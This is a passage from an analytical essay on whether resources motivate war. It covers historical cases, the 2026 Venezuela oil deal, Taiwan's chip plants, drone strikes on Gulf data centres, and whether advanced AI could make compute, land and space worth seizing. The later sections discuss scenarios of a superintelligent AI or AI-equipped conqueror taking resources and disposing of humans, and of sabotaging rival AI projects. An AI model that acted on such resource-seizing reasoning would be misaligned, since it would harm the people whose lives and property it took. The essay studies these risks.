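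Nicolas Berman and three co-authors studied mining and violence across Africa from 1997 to 2010 in *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017). They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and recorded the violence and any mines for 14 minerals in each. When the world price of a mineral rose, violence increased in the squares where companies mined it. They estimate that the long rise in mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period.

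The study's most useful finding for the resource motive is that armed groups fought more in other places after taking control of a mining area. The mine had become a way to pay for war, whatever the group's original aim. The data cover large commercial mines much better than the pits where people dig by hand, so the study may miss some of the places where armed groups find it easiest to collect money.

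These results suggest that economic booms don't always bring peace. Higher wages give potential recruits something to lose by fighting, but income concentrated in a few wells or mines makes those sites more worth capturing. The effect of a boom on conflict may therefore depend less on its size than on who gets paid.

### California, 1846 to 1873

In most of these cases, the attackers wanted something the victims could hand over and survive. But in California, settlers wanted the land, and many had little use for the people on it. The Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846, when the United States began its conquest, to about 30,000 by 1870. Disease, hunger and forced removal killed many Native Californians. The historian Benjamin Madley went through records of individual killings for *An American Genocide* (2016) and estimated that non-Indians had killed about 9,500 to 16,000 by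 1873, and probably more.

Prospectors found gold in 1848, and by 1860 California had about 380,000 inhabitants, nearly all of them newcomers or their children. Miners fouled the rivers where Native people fished, and ranchers' cattle ate the seeds they gathered and drove off the game. Some hungry Native people took cattle, and settlers responded by killing whole villages. Thefts and raids did happen in some places, but settlers also used them as a pretext for killing people who had stolen nothing.

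California raised about $1.5 million for militia expeditions against Native people, and the federal government later repaid much of it. Ranchers could therefore have their Native neighbours driven off or killed at public expense, and men without ranches could earn pay for doing it. In his 1851 message to the legislature, California's first governor, Peter Burnett, said that a war of extermination would continue "until the Indian race becomes extinct".

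Land alone doesn't explain why settlers killed people when they could have moved them. Federal officials negotiated 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have set aside large reservations, but the Senate rejected them after Californians objected to giving up land that might contain gold. Racial contempt made the killing easier to order and excuse. Historians still disagree about whether to call the catastrophe a genocide, partly because officials' intentions differed and many people died of other causes.

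Settlers wanted some Native labour. An 1850 state law let them take custody of Native children and force adults to work, and kidnappers killed parents to sell their children. But the gold rush brought so many other workers that few employers depended on Native people for long. This fits the prediction of Esteban and colleagues that mass killing becomes more likely when the victims' labour adds little to what the killers can get from the land.

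In German South West Africa, now Namibia, there was an economic argument against the killing. Settlers had been taking land and cattle from the Herero, who rebelled in 1904. The German commander, Lothar von Trotha, drove them into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot any who remained. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected that the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers, but tens of thousands died. Germany then confiscated their land and made the survivors work for settlers. The wish for land helps explain the rebellion and the confiscation, but Trotha's campaign destroyed much of the labour the settlers wanted, so any explanation of it has to include racism and his idea of total victory.

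### Conquerors who wanted taxpayers

Around 1230 some Mongol nobles proposed clearing northern China of its farmers and turning the fields into pasture. Chinese accounts say that Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the ruler Ögedei, saved the farmers by arguing that the Mongols should tax them instead. He said the region could then supply 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 pieces of silk and 400,000 sacks of grain a year. Ögedei let him try, and the revenue came in. The story comes from Yelü Chucai's admirers, who may have embellished it, but a coalition that wanted only resources should find his reasoning persuasive.

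The Normans made a similar choice in most of England after 1066. They took nearly all the great estates from the English nobility but kept the peasants to work them, since conquerors like these wanted the harvest and did not plan to farm the land themselves. After revolts in 1069, they also laid waste to much of the north to keep the rest of the kingdom obedient.

Nazi Germany kept the factories running in conquered France and collected payments, but in the Soviet Union its officials planned to take large amounts of grain for the army and for Germany. They noted in May 1941 that tens of millions of people would starve as a result. They saw people in Soviet cities as eating food that Germans could have. The army never managed to carry out the whole plan, but it let about two million Soviet prisoners die within months, mostly of hunger, cold and disease.

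Germany's rulers were short of food, remembered the hunger of the First World War, and regarded Slavs and Jews as people who should disappear. No one can neatly divide the deaths between these motives. But as the war dragged on and German factories ran short of workers, the regime began to feed some prisoners enough to use them as forced labour. It still held them in contempt, but it now needed their work. This saved some lives but didn't protect anyone the regime considered useless.

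### Venezuela's oil

The January 2026 attack on Venezuela is the clearest recent case of a government naming a resource as its aim. Hours after American commandos captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, President Trump named oil as a leading motive and said the United States would "take back the oil". Within days, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's plans for Venezuelan oil are rapidly unfolding* (2026), Trump said that Venezuela would turn over up to 50 million barrels, worth up to $2.8 billion, and that he would control the money for the benefit of both peoples. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would control the country's oil sales indefinitely.

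The United States left Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge and put pressure on her instead of occupying the oilfields. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Venezuela couldn't move its oil without American permission and called this "tremendous leverage", according to The New York Sun's *Trump Administration Plans Much Broader Control of Venezuelan Oil Than Previously Stated* (2026). In Schelling's terms, Washington made someone give it what it wanted rather than taking it by force.

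Meierding (2026) acknowledged in *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab* that the raid did not fit her theory well. She concluded that the United States had avoided or could ignore three of her four costs. The raid was too small to damage the oil industry, there were no American troops on land for opponents to attack, and no other country was willing to challenge the United States by force. She thought the administration had underestimated the fourth cost, because restoring Venezuela's former output would take about $100 billion and the oil companies were wary of investing it.

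Some of that money had begun to appear by the autumn. On 28 August Trump announced a deal that gives the United States majority control of an estimated 65 billion barrels of oil, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Delivering on President Trump's Promise to Unleash Prosperity and Security* (2026). Days later Chevron agreed to invest more than $7 billion over five years. But Chevron had never left Venezuela, and other large American companies have been slower to return.

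The deal works through North American Blue Energy Partners, a two-year-old private company with rights to 17 oilfields. CSIS's *Understanding the Implications of the U.S.-Venezuela Oil Deal* (2026) sets out the White House's published terms. The Pentagon gets 35% of the firm's parent company. The US government can buy 20% of the oil at cost, has first refusal on the rest, and can veto any director. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubts that an unelected interim government can lawfully grant 100-year concessions, and warns that an elected one might repudiate them. Rodríguez says the agreement lasts 25 years, will bring in more than $100 billion of investment, and leaves Venezuela as the owner of its oil. Wright also denies that the United States is stealing it.

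So far the gain is tiny by American standards. The company says it produced about 230,000 barrels a day in November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Oil Operator Eyes 250,000 Barrels* (2026). A fifth of that is 46,000 barrels, or about 0.2% of what Americans use. If a barrel costs $20 to produce and sells for $56, as it did in January, buying that share at cost saves the government about $600 million a year. At the company's target of a million barrels a day, the saving would be about $2.6 billion, less than 0.01% of the American economy. The stake in the parent company could be worth much more. The White House speaks of hundreds of billions of dollars, but that depends on decades of production and on future Venezuelan governments keeping the deal.

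A few people could gain enormously. Brown, Davis and Rotella (2026) reviewed the 18-page agreement in *The Secret Terms of Trump’s Venezuelan Oil Deal* and found that it gives long-term control of the enterprise to a small group, largely handpicked by the Trump administration, and that a holding company in Barbados hides the identity of its investors. Diminishing marginal value can make extra oil almost worthless to a rich country as a whole without restraining the people who stand to make a fortune from it.

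Oil was not the only motive. Meierding lists others, including removing Maduro, pressuring Cuba, reducing immigration and pushing rivals out of the hemisphere. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) saw an attempt to win votes in the midterm elections. Trump may even have stressed oil because a profitable war is easier to sell to American voters than a costly one, in which case oil was partly a pretext. But his government spent the following months arranging to control the oil, which is hard to explain if he didn't want it.

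### Greenland and eastern Congo

Greenland shows how much expected resistance matters. Trump has said since his first term that the United States should acquire the island, usually citing national security. Mike Waltz, then his incoming national security adviser, said in January 2025 that critical minerals were also a reason. A year later, just after the raid on Caracas, Rubio reportedly told lawmakers that Trump intended to buy Greenland. European leaders replied that it "belongs to its people" and reminded the United States of its duties as a NATO ally. They had said very little against the attack on Venezuela. Meierding doubts that Greenland would serve as many American aims as Venezuela did, and expects other countries to resist more strongly.

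In 2024 the rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo whose mines supply a notable share of the world's coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronics. United Nations experts estimated that the group was collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade there. In early 2025, with help from Rwandan troops, M23 also captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu. Both M23 and Rwanda give reasons other than minerals for fighting. M23 says it protects Congolese Tutsis, and Rwanda says it is defending itself against a militia with roots in the genocide of 1994.

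On this evidence, minerals at least help pay for the war, as Berman and colleagues would predict. They may also have become an aim, since a group that earns its living from a mine has a reason to keep fighting for it. Rwanda's fear of the militia is real, but it doesn't explain why M23 needed to run a coltan market. Congo's government offered the United States access to its minerals in the hope of getting protection, so both sides were using minerals to gain strength.

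### Were the attackers poor or already rich?

*Explaining the Oil Wars Myth*, a chapter of Meierding's 2020 book, uses the names Mad Max and El Dorado for two stories people tell about wars for resources. In the Mad Max story, people fight because they will die without the resource, while in the El Dorado story they fight to get richer. If every resource war fit the Mad Max story, such wars would end once everyone had enough.

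Some of these groups were short of money or oil. Saddam Hussein was close to bankruptcy, Japan faced an American oil embargo, and the Colombian recruits had lost much of their income. It is less clear whether the Ngogo chimpanzees faced a shortage. They lived in a favourable forest, but their community was extremely large, and Wood and colleagues think the extra land eased competition for food among its members.

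The United States in 2026 doesn't fit the Mad Max story at all, because it has 46 billion barrels of oil reserves and can easily afford to buy more oil. Nineteenth-century California is a mixed case. Many of the miners arrived with very little, but a rich, fast-growing country backed them, and ranchers who already owned thousands of cattle paid for some of the killing.

Examples of rich countries attacking others don't show how much wealth discourages attacks, because wealth also buys armies. A poor country that wanted Venezuela's oil could not have sent commandos to Caracas. A better test is whether countries attack less for land and resources as they get richer, given the same opportunity. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner argue that they do, and that this is why the great powers gave up their colonies. They say development makes seizing land and minerals less profitable,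 and rising wages make soldiers expensive. The effect of wages is the same opportunity cost effect seen on Colombia's coffee farms, applied to empires.

Their theory fits the broad decline of colonial conquest, but the same decades also brought nationalism, nuclear weapons and a legal ban on conquest, any of which could explain much of the decline. The theory also suggests that high wages restrain a government less when an attack needs little labor. Wages hardly mattered in the Caracas raid, which needed few soldiers and lasted a few hours, so a rich government that wanted only a little more oil could get it at what looked like a very low price.

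## Could AI make compute, energy and space worth seizing?

Brooks argues that advanced economies are poor targets for conquest, partly because they depend on skilled and willing workers. AI that could do nearly all paid work would weaken that argument. Most income would then come from chips, power plants, land and minerals, which an attacker can capture, and a conqueror could produce almost as much without the inhabitants' work.

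### When the inhabitants stop being the prize

Suppose South's economy produces 100 a year. If North occupies it today, output falls by half because southerners hide, flee or work badly. They need 30 of the remaining 50 to live on, and guarding them costs 15, so North keeps 5. North could get 10 a year by trading with a free South, so it has no economic reason to invade, even if victory is certain and the war costs nothing.

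Now suppose North has robots and AI systems that can farm, mine and manage South's land without any southerners. Output after the conquest stays at 100, and maintaining the machines costs 10. If the southerners stay, feeding and guarding them still costs 45, so North keeps 45 a year, well above what it got from trade. If North drives them out or kills them, it keeps 90 a year.

The essay *AGI and war* applies this reasoning to the United States and Mexico. An American army could probably occupy Mexico today, but most of what Mexico produces comes from its people, who are hard to control, and the United States would lose a valuable trading partner. After artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, people would get their income from property instead of work, and property is much easier to steal than people. The conquerors could kill the population,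 replace it with copies of their own AIs and trade with the territory as before.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares advanced AI to oil. A government that gets its income from oil has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect governments and firms that get their income from AI to have equally little reason to invest in people, while land, energy, compute and robots keep their value. They quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who estimates a roughly one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

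Drago and Laine write about how rulers treat their own citizens, but a conqueror would have the same incentive and less loyalty to restrain them. Their evidence also shows that the incentive doesn't determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists whom Drago and Laine cite, think that much depends on how rulers assess the threats to their hold on power, which would give little protection to a conquered people who can't threaten anyone.

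A richer prize need not cause a war, since South could hand over more of it under threat. But AI could leave less room for a bargain. When each side would lose 10 of the valley's 100 plots in a war, the two could disagree by up to 20 percentage points about North's chance of winning and still find a division both preferred to fighting. If robots did the fighting and quickly rebuilt the barns, so that each side lost only 2 plots, a disagreement of more than 4 points would rule out a deal. Trade may also restrain governments less. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which automated farms, mines and factories make states more self-sufficient, so they have less to lose by falling out with their neighbours.

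### Would a conqueror still need people?

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that a much stronger party often does better by leaving its victims something. The paper models a superintelligent AI that wants resources and cares nothing for people, but most of the reasoning would also fit a human coalition. Taking too much drives people away if they can escape to a rival ruler. Even if they can't, a patient ruler wants something left to take next year. For example, seizing South's whole harvest, including the seed, brings North 100 once, while taking 40 a year brings it 120 by the third year. Even a ruler with no lasting interest in the southerners can't steal what they haven't made yet, so if they refuse to produce more than they need to live, it has to pay them in advance for anything extra.

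Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the taker, they can't leave, and the taker is short-sighted. But his argument also depends on people producing more than the taker could get from the same land and energy without them. In the example with robots, North could make 90 a year from South's land without the southerners, so a tribute of 40 would give it no reason to keep them there.

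Economists sometimes answer with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that trade benefits both parties even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that this assumes both parties go on existing. The principle doesn't show that people could make more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could. Similarly, a horse can be sent to the glue factory if its work is worth less than the hay it eats.

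Yudkowsky's objection seems right for a world where machines can do everything more cheaply than people. Thompson's argument is stronger before that point, while a conqueror would still need people for some work. It might hold for longer if the conquerors preferred human company, teachers or servants.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi gives a different reason for restraint. He argues that if AIs could own property, they would come to rely on the property system and would not steal from humans or kill them, because doing so would undermine a system very valuable to them. An AI might also fear being the next victim. The same reasoning could restrain a firm or a state with large holdings. However, owners can take from outsiders without losing confidence in their own titles, as California's ranchers did when they bought and sold land under American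 law while driving Native people off it.

### What would an attacker get by capturing chips?

Compute has some of the features that make a resource worth stealing. It is scarce, it is extremely valuable for its size, and only one party at a time can use a given chip's capacity. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs at least $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That is more than 80 times the roughly $600 million the American government might save each year by buying its share of the Venezuelan company's oil at cost.

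But chips lose value much faster than oil does. Suppose $30 billion of the data centre's cost is chips, and the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years. After a four-year war, the winner could buy equally powerful new chips for $7.5 billion. Oil that stayed in the ground would still be as useful as when the war began. The longest-lasting parts of a data centre are its site, its buildings and its connection to the power grid, which are more ordinary things to seize.

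The attacker may also be unable to use the chips, because their owners could smash them or erase the keys needed to run the software on them. A captured chip factory would be even harder to use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines need its spare parts and engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

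In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to have substantial bargaining power early in a rapid expansion of AI, because chips would be the bottleneck and factories are slow to build. An attacker would have to capture or win over several of these countries to control the whole supply chain.

A model is easier to take, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are files that a thief can copy. A coalition that only wants to use a rival's model therefore has more reason to hack the rival than to invade it. The rival keeps its model but loses its lead, and if it valued the model for that lead, it may regard the copying as a serious attack. The coalition also needs chips to run the copy, so it could want more compute after the theft than before.

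Electricity is a weaker motive for conquest so far. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice what they used in 2025. That would be only about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency says slow grid connections and equipment shortages are holding back growth, and an invasion would probably make both worse.

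### Do Taiwan's chip plants invite an attack or deter one?

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Many Taiwanese call this dominance a silicon shield, on the theory that China would not risk cutting off chips its own economy needs. The shield is also supposed to give the United States a reason to defend the island. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* cites a 2022 industry report that forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwan's chip supply stopped.

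Taiwan's chip plants do not explain well why China wants to rule the island, since that wish is decades older than they are. They might still affect whether and when China attacks. If China hoped to run the plants, it would need a quick victory that left them undamaged and their suppliers willing to cooperate, which would be very hard to achieve. In 2021 the strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded. Such a threat would remove most of what China could gain from seizing them, but not its nationalist reasons for invading.

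It would also leave China with a possible reason to want the plants destroyed. China would suffer if they stopped, but the United States might suffer more, especially since American export controls have limited how many of the best chips China can buy. The tighter those controls are, the less China has to lose by cutting off everyone's supply. China doesn't seem to be acting on this reasoning at the moment. The Straits Times quotes an assessment by American intelligence agencies that China's leaders have no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

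The United States is trying to depend less on Taiwan for chips. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, which will pay for ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Even when these are finished, only about 30% of the company's most advanced capacity will be in the United States, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026).

The foreign-policy analyst Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that the investment could still help draw the United States into a war. He thinks it may come to look like a large bribe for American protection, and argues that guarding chip plants isn't a good enough reason to fight a nuclear-armed China so close to its coast. He thinks the chip plants in Arizona are meant to strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield, but in the long run they may weaken it,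 because they should reduce what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell. For now, even American-made chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final step before use, so Washington still has a strong economic interest in the island.

### Attacking compute to deny it

The first physical attacks on large commercial data centres were attempts to deny compute, not to gain it. In March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drone strikes affected three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The outages disrupted banks and airports and closed the Emirates' stock market for two days, according to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran, according to CNN's *AI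 data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in mid-September.

Iran captured no chips, but it didn't need to capture them to do harm. A data centre is essentially a warehouse full of expensive equipment, so a cheap drone can do enormous damage. Iran said it hit the Bahrain site again in July because Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence. The same building may serve an army, a bank and an AI company at once, which makes it easy for an attacker to call it a military target.

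Diminishing marginal value does much less to prevent attacks of this kind. If North already has all the chips it can use, it gains little by capturing South's. But if it wants to stay ahead of South, or fears what South will do with its chips, it can gain just as much by destroying them as it would if it had few of its own. It also doesn't have to conquer or hold territory, so it avoids many of the costs that make looting unprofitable.

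In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that this vulnerability could keep the peace. They expect a state that sees a rival close to building a dominant AI to sabotage the project, for fear of being ruled by the rival or by an AI that nobody controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar fear that a state with superintelligence could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account, the sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to bombing power plants or data centres. If every government knew this, none would try to race ahead alone. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear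 doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on which steps would provoke which responses, and build data centres far from cities.

The attacks in the Gulf support one part of this proposal by showing how easily a much weaker state can damage data centres. They give less support to the idea that sabotage would stop an AI project, because operators can usually move data and work to another site, and the Gulf states remained committed to AI after the attacks. A project spread over many sites, or one that advanced mainly through better software, would be harder to stop. The threat also works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. They may start the war the threat was meant to prevent if they strike too early, or lose the ability to strike if they wait too long.

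### A temporary lead in space

The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. MacAskill worries that the first country or company able to use it on a large scale could outgrow everyone else without fighting them. He thinks the default rule may be "seizers keepers", where whoever takes a resource first keeps it indefinitely.

Suppose North and South can each double their holdings in space every year, and North starts one year earlier. North will own twice as much as South while both are growing, and two-thirds of everything once nothing is left to claim. With a five-year lead, it would own 32 times as much as South, or 97% of the total. A country that falls behind on Earth can often catch up by copying the leader's technology, but copying wouldn't help South once all the sunlight had been claimed.

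In this story, South has a reason to attack North's launch sites early, even though North has attacked nobody. While there is still empty space to claim, North has less reason to conquer South, because it can get far more by expanding. But once North has 32 times South's resources, South can't resist any demand North makes, and South can see this coming.

MacAskill suggests that governments delay the scramble or agree on limits in advance. For instance, a treaty might ban large claims but take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space would break it, and the United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction. He thinks limits on physical expansion may be easier to enforce than limits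 on AI software, since power stations and factories are slow to build and hard to hide. He also warns that most governments probably won't take the matter seriously until a few years before it becomes urgent.

### Would markets undo an early grab?

In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that this worry repeats a mistake of Karl Marx, who saw wealth and power gathering in a few hands and predicted that capitalism would end in crisis. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither man's company dominates world markets today. Owners sell or rent resources to whoever can use them best. If they hold out for a higher price, they encourage others to invent substitutes. Goldstein and Salib conclude that clear private claims of moderate size usually work better than common ownership, even if the claims go to whoever arrives first.

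Trade would change who uses the resources, but it would do much less to change who is rich. Suppose North has claimed 90 asteroids and South 10, and that an asteroid produces 1 unit a year when North works it and 2 when South does. If North rents 80 of its asteroids to South for 1.5 units a year each, total output rises from 110 to 190. North's income rises from 90 to 130 and South's from 20 to 60, so North still gets more than two-thirds of the total, even though South now works 90 of the 100 asteroids.

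This trade also depends on enforced property rights. If North could seize South's machines and run them equally well, it could have the whole 190. If South expected that, it would have little reason to build them. North would need a reason to keep paying, such as South's ability to defend itself, North's inability to work the machines, or an enforcer stronger than both. Standard Oil had to submit when American courts broke it up in 1911, but a coalition that held most of the sun's energy might face no court able to compel it.

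Goldstein and Salib partly acknowledge this problem in their defence of democracy. They use a model in which the rich agree to lasting taxes because they fear revolution. Goldstein and Salib accept that the rich would have no special incentive to share if the danger of revolution fell to zero. But they think the danger may persist, because new technology could put powerful weapons in ordinary people's hands, or because governments' own AI agents could have demands. That might protect citizens against their rulers, but a weak coalition on another planet would need some way to threaten the strong one.

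MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that two parties would have nothing to trade if they valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last and had no preference about timing, since any resource one gained the other would lose. Goldstein and Salib answer that the two could still specialise. If one developed better engines and the other better computers, both could reach and use more galaxies before the universe's expansion carried them out of range. This shows that even coalitions with insatiable wants can gain from peaceful trade but, as before, it doesn't show that the stronger one would gain more from trade than from taking everything.

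A joint AI enforcer of the kind Shulman described might fill the gap if it also protected property. But as *Freeing Thucydides* points out, such a settlement would favour whoever was strong when the parties made it, so an agreement after the scramble for space would probably let North keep its 97%. One commenter on the essay doubts that the powers would agree at all, and thinks the fear of losing could drive them to war as the stakes rose.

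### Can settlers who care about welfare keep up?

Carlsmith's "locusts", which only want to expand, pose a different problem, because they might spread faster than rivals that stop to use the resources they claim. Shulman gave a hopeful answer in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time, one aiming to fill it with happy lives and the other only to spread.

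Shulman argued that the first civilisation could expand almost as fast as the second by postponing the happy lives. Its probes would race outward, build more probes at each star and start creating good lives only once the frontier had moved on. The few extra instructions they carried might slow them by as little as one part in a trillion. By the time the second civilisation had travelled 10 billion light-years, the first would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are within reach, so the race would end before the gap grew large enough to matter.

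The plan requires extraordinary patience, which may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. It also assumes that the probes copy their instructions without harmful errors, and that settlers can defend a star once they have claimed it. If locusts could easily take settled stars, the settlers would have to keep spending their resources on defence instead of on good lives.

If Shulman is right, a coalition that cares about welfare can expect a fair share of resources without destroying fast-growing rivals before the race begins, so it has less reason to attack them. But it would have to join the race, and at first it would use resources almost as wastefully as those rivals. Two coalitions that both cared about welfare could avoid much of this waste by dividing the galaxies in advance, if each could trust the other to stay on its own side.

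## Would people on full reflection still want what others have?

People change their minds about what they want, unlike Shulman's settlers and their rivals, and gRR doubted that anyone who had thought everything through would kill just to have more of a resource. The hope is that reflection would remove mistakes and grudges, and that the remaining wants would take few resources to satisfy or be easy to share.

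Arbital gives examples of how reflection might change what people want. Someone set on revenge against the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. A campaigner against green shoes believes he is acting out of goodness, but a printout of his emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards the people who wear them. Reflection might also change the minds of some northerners who want South's plots. They may believe a false story that South stole the land from their grandparents, or they may dislike southerners and have found a respectable reason for wanting the land.

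Other northerners simply want more, and the hope is that they can have it without others giving up much. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people would be nearly satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant, prosperous society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get almost everything they wanted without having to persuade each other.

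### A vote for everyone

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on what people would want on full reflection, but only where those wishes agree. For example, the AI would stop a machine from turning everyone into paperclips but wouldn't interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings.

CEV counts everyone alive, including small children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI, partly for fairness and partly to avoid what Arbital calls "slap-fights over world domination". If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's, she has to convince Carol and Dennis that her wishes are more likely than Bob's to match their own. All four could more easily agree to count everyone.

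People can also agree on a method while disagreeing about the answer. Two scientists whose estimates of an electron's mass differ by a factor of a million would each hate to see the other's figure built into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Agreeing on a method is easiest before anyone knows the result, just as North and South found it easiest to agree on an equal split while neither knew who would win.

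One commenter on Arbital doubts that equal votes are such an obvious point of agreement. A rich person may want votes to reflect present influence, a traditionalist may want to count the dead, and a parent of many children may want to count future generations. Equal votes would also take away most of the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. That rule would give more influence to those with more power, just as the bargaining range favors the stronger side. If North has an 80% chance of winning a war, it has little reason to accept an equal vote just because South thinks it fair.

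### What if most people are selfish at heart?

Yudkowsky describes a different difficulty, the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of people, after any reasonable extrapolation, would be happy with a world where they had rights but could own artificial people as slaves. Suppose they would also enjoy it so much that even a minority's strong objections couldn't outweigh their wishes. The people building the AI would then have good reason not to let everyone's combined volition decide the future.

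His suggested answer gives the project's contributors a limited veto. The AI works out everyone's extrapolated volition, then checks whether the contributors' extrapolated selves would find the result too horrible to allow. They can accept or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. If they reject this version too, the AI shuts down safely.

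The people it leaves out can hardly object, since they think it fine to act without regard for others. In the valley, a northerner who would drive out the southerners whenever it was safe would lose that part of his vote. But the veto protects South only if the AI's builders would object to driving the southerners out. If North's ruling faction built the AI, whether the result was too horrible would depend on that faction's own volition.

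### Disputes that growth doesn't settle

The Arbital commenter who questioned equal votes also thinks growth would satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but not people who have wishes about the rest of the world. The commenter adds that, from an altruistic point of view, those wishes matter most.

Suppose two people are neither selfish nor mistaken about the facts, but one wants distant galaxies left wild and the other wants them full of people. Finding twice as many galaxies would double each person's share, but they would still disagree about what should happen to every galaxy. If the first objects to people settling even one, finding more would mean more settlements he objects to.

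A reply pointed the commenter to sections on selfish bastards and on including everyone, which had been missing from the original page, and admitted that they probably wouldn't satisfy the objection. They don't satisfy it, because the veto guards against people who care about nobody else, and the commenter's problem would arise even if everyone were kind.

### How different would people's ideal worlds be?

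In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explores whether even small differences in values would make people's ideal futures almost worthless to each other. He starts from Yudkowsky's view that human value is fragile. For instance, an AI with every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever.

The general argument is that two sets of values can agree about familiar choices but diverge when someone searches very hard for the best possible outcome. They agree about familiar choices because people formed both by thinking about those choices. The best outcome by one standard may lie far outside that range, where nothing ensures that it is also good by the other. Suppose one northerner loves temples and another loves concert halls. In the valley, the same large stone building might delight them both. Given a galaxy each and perfect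 technology, they might build things that had nothing in common.

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AIs, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't also apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with blissful lives in a simulation, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future without value. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who notes that utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all approve of charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, but that following their principles to extremes would lead to completely different universes. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best. Carlsmith calls two such versions hedonium-1 and hedonium-2, and each group might see the other's galaxies as wasted.

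MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that people agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these help with almost any aim, so the agreement will weaken once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move far apart, just as two walkers who start at the same spot will be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but may not be after 100 miles. If there are moral truths, better reasoning might bring people's views back together, though MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could learn those truths and not care to act on them.

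The online essay *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* objects to Yudkowsky's proposal on the grounds that the further an AI extrapolates people's wishes, the less those wishes will agree. If you know that people are Marxists or fundamentalist Christians, you can't tell much about whether they are polite or kind, but you can tell a great deal about how they would redesign the universe. The essay argues that it would therefore be better to find the common ground first and extrapolate afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would mostly consider how people would respond to concrete situations they could live in, not the slogans they now repeat. That might remove some disagreements, but he was unsure how much weight the slogans should get.

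### Reasons to doubt the argument

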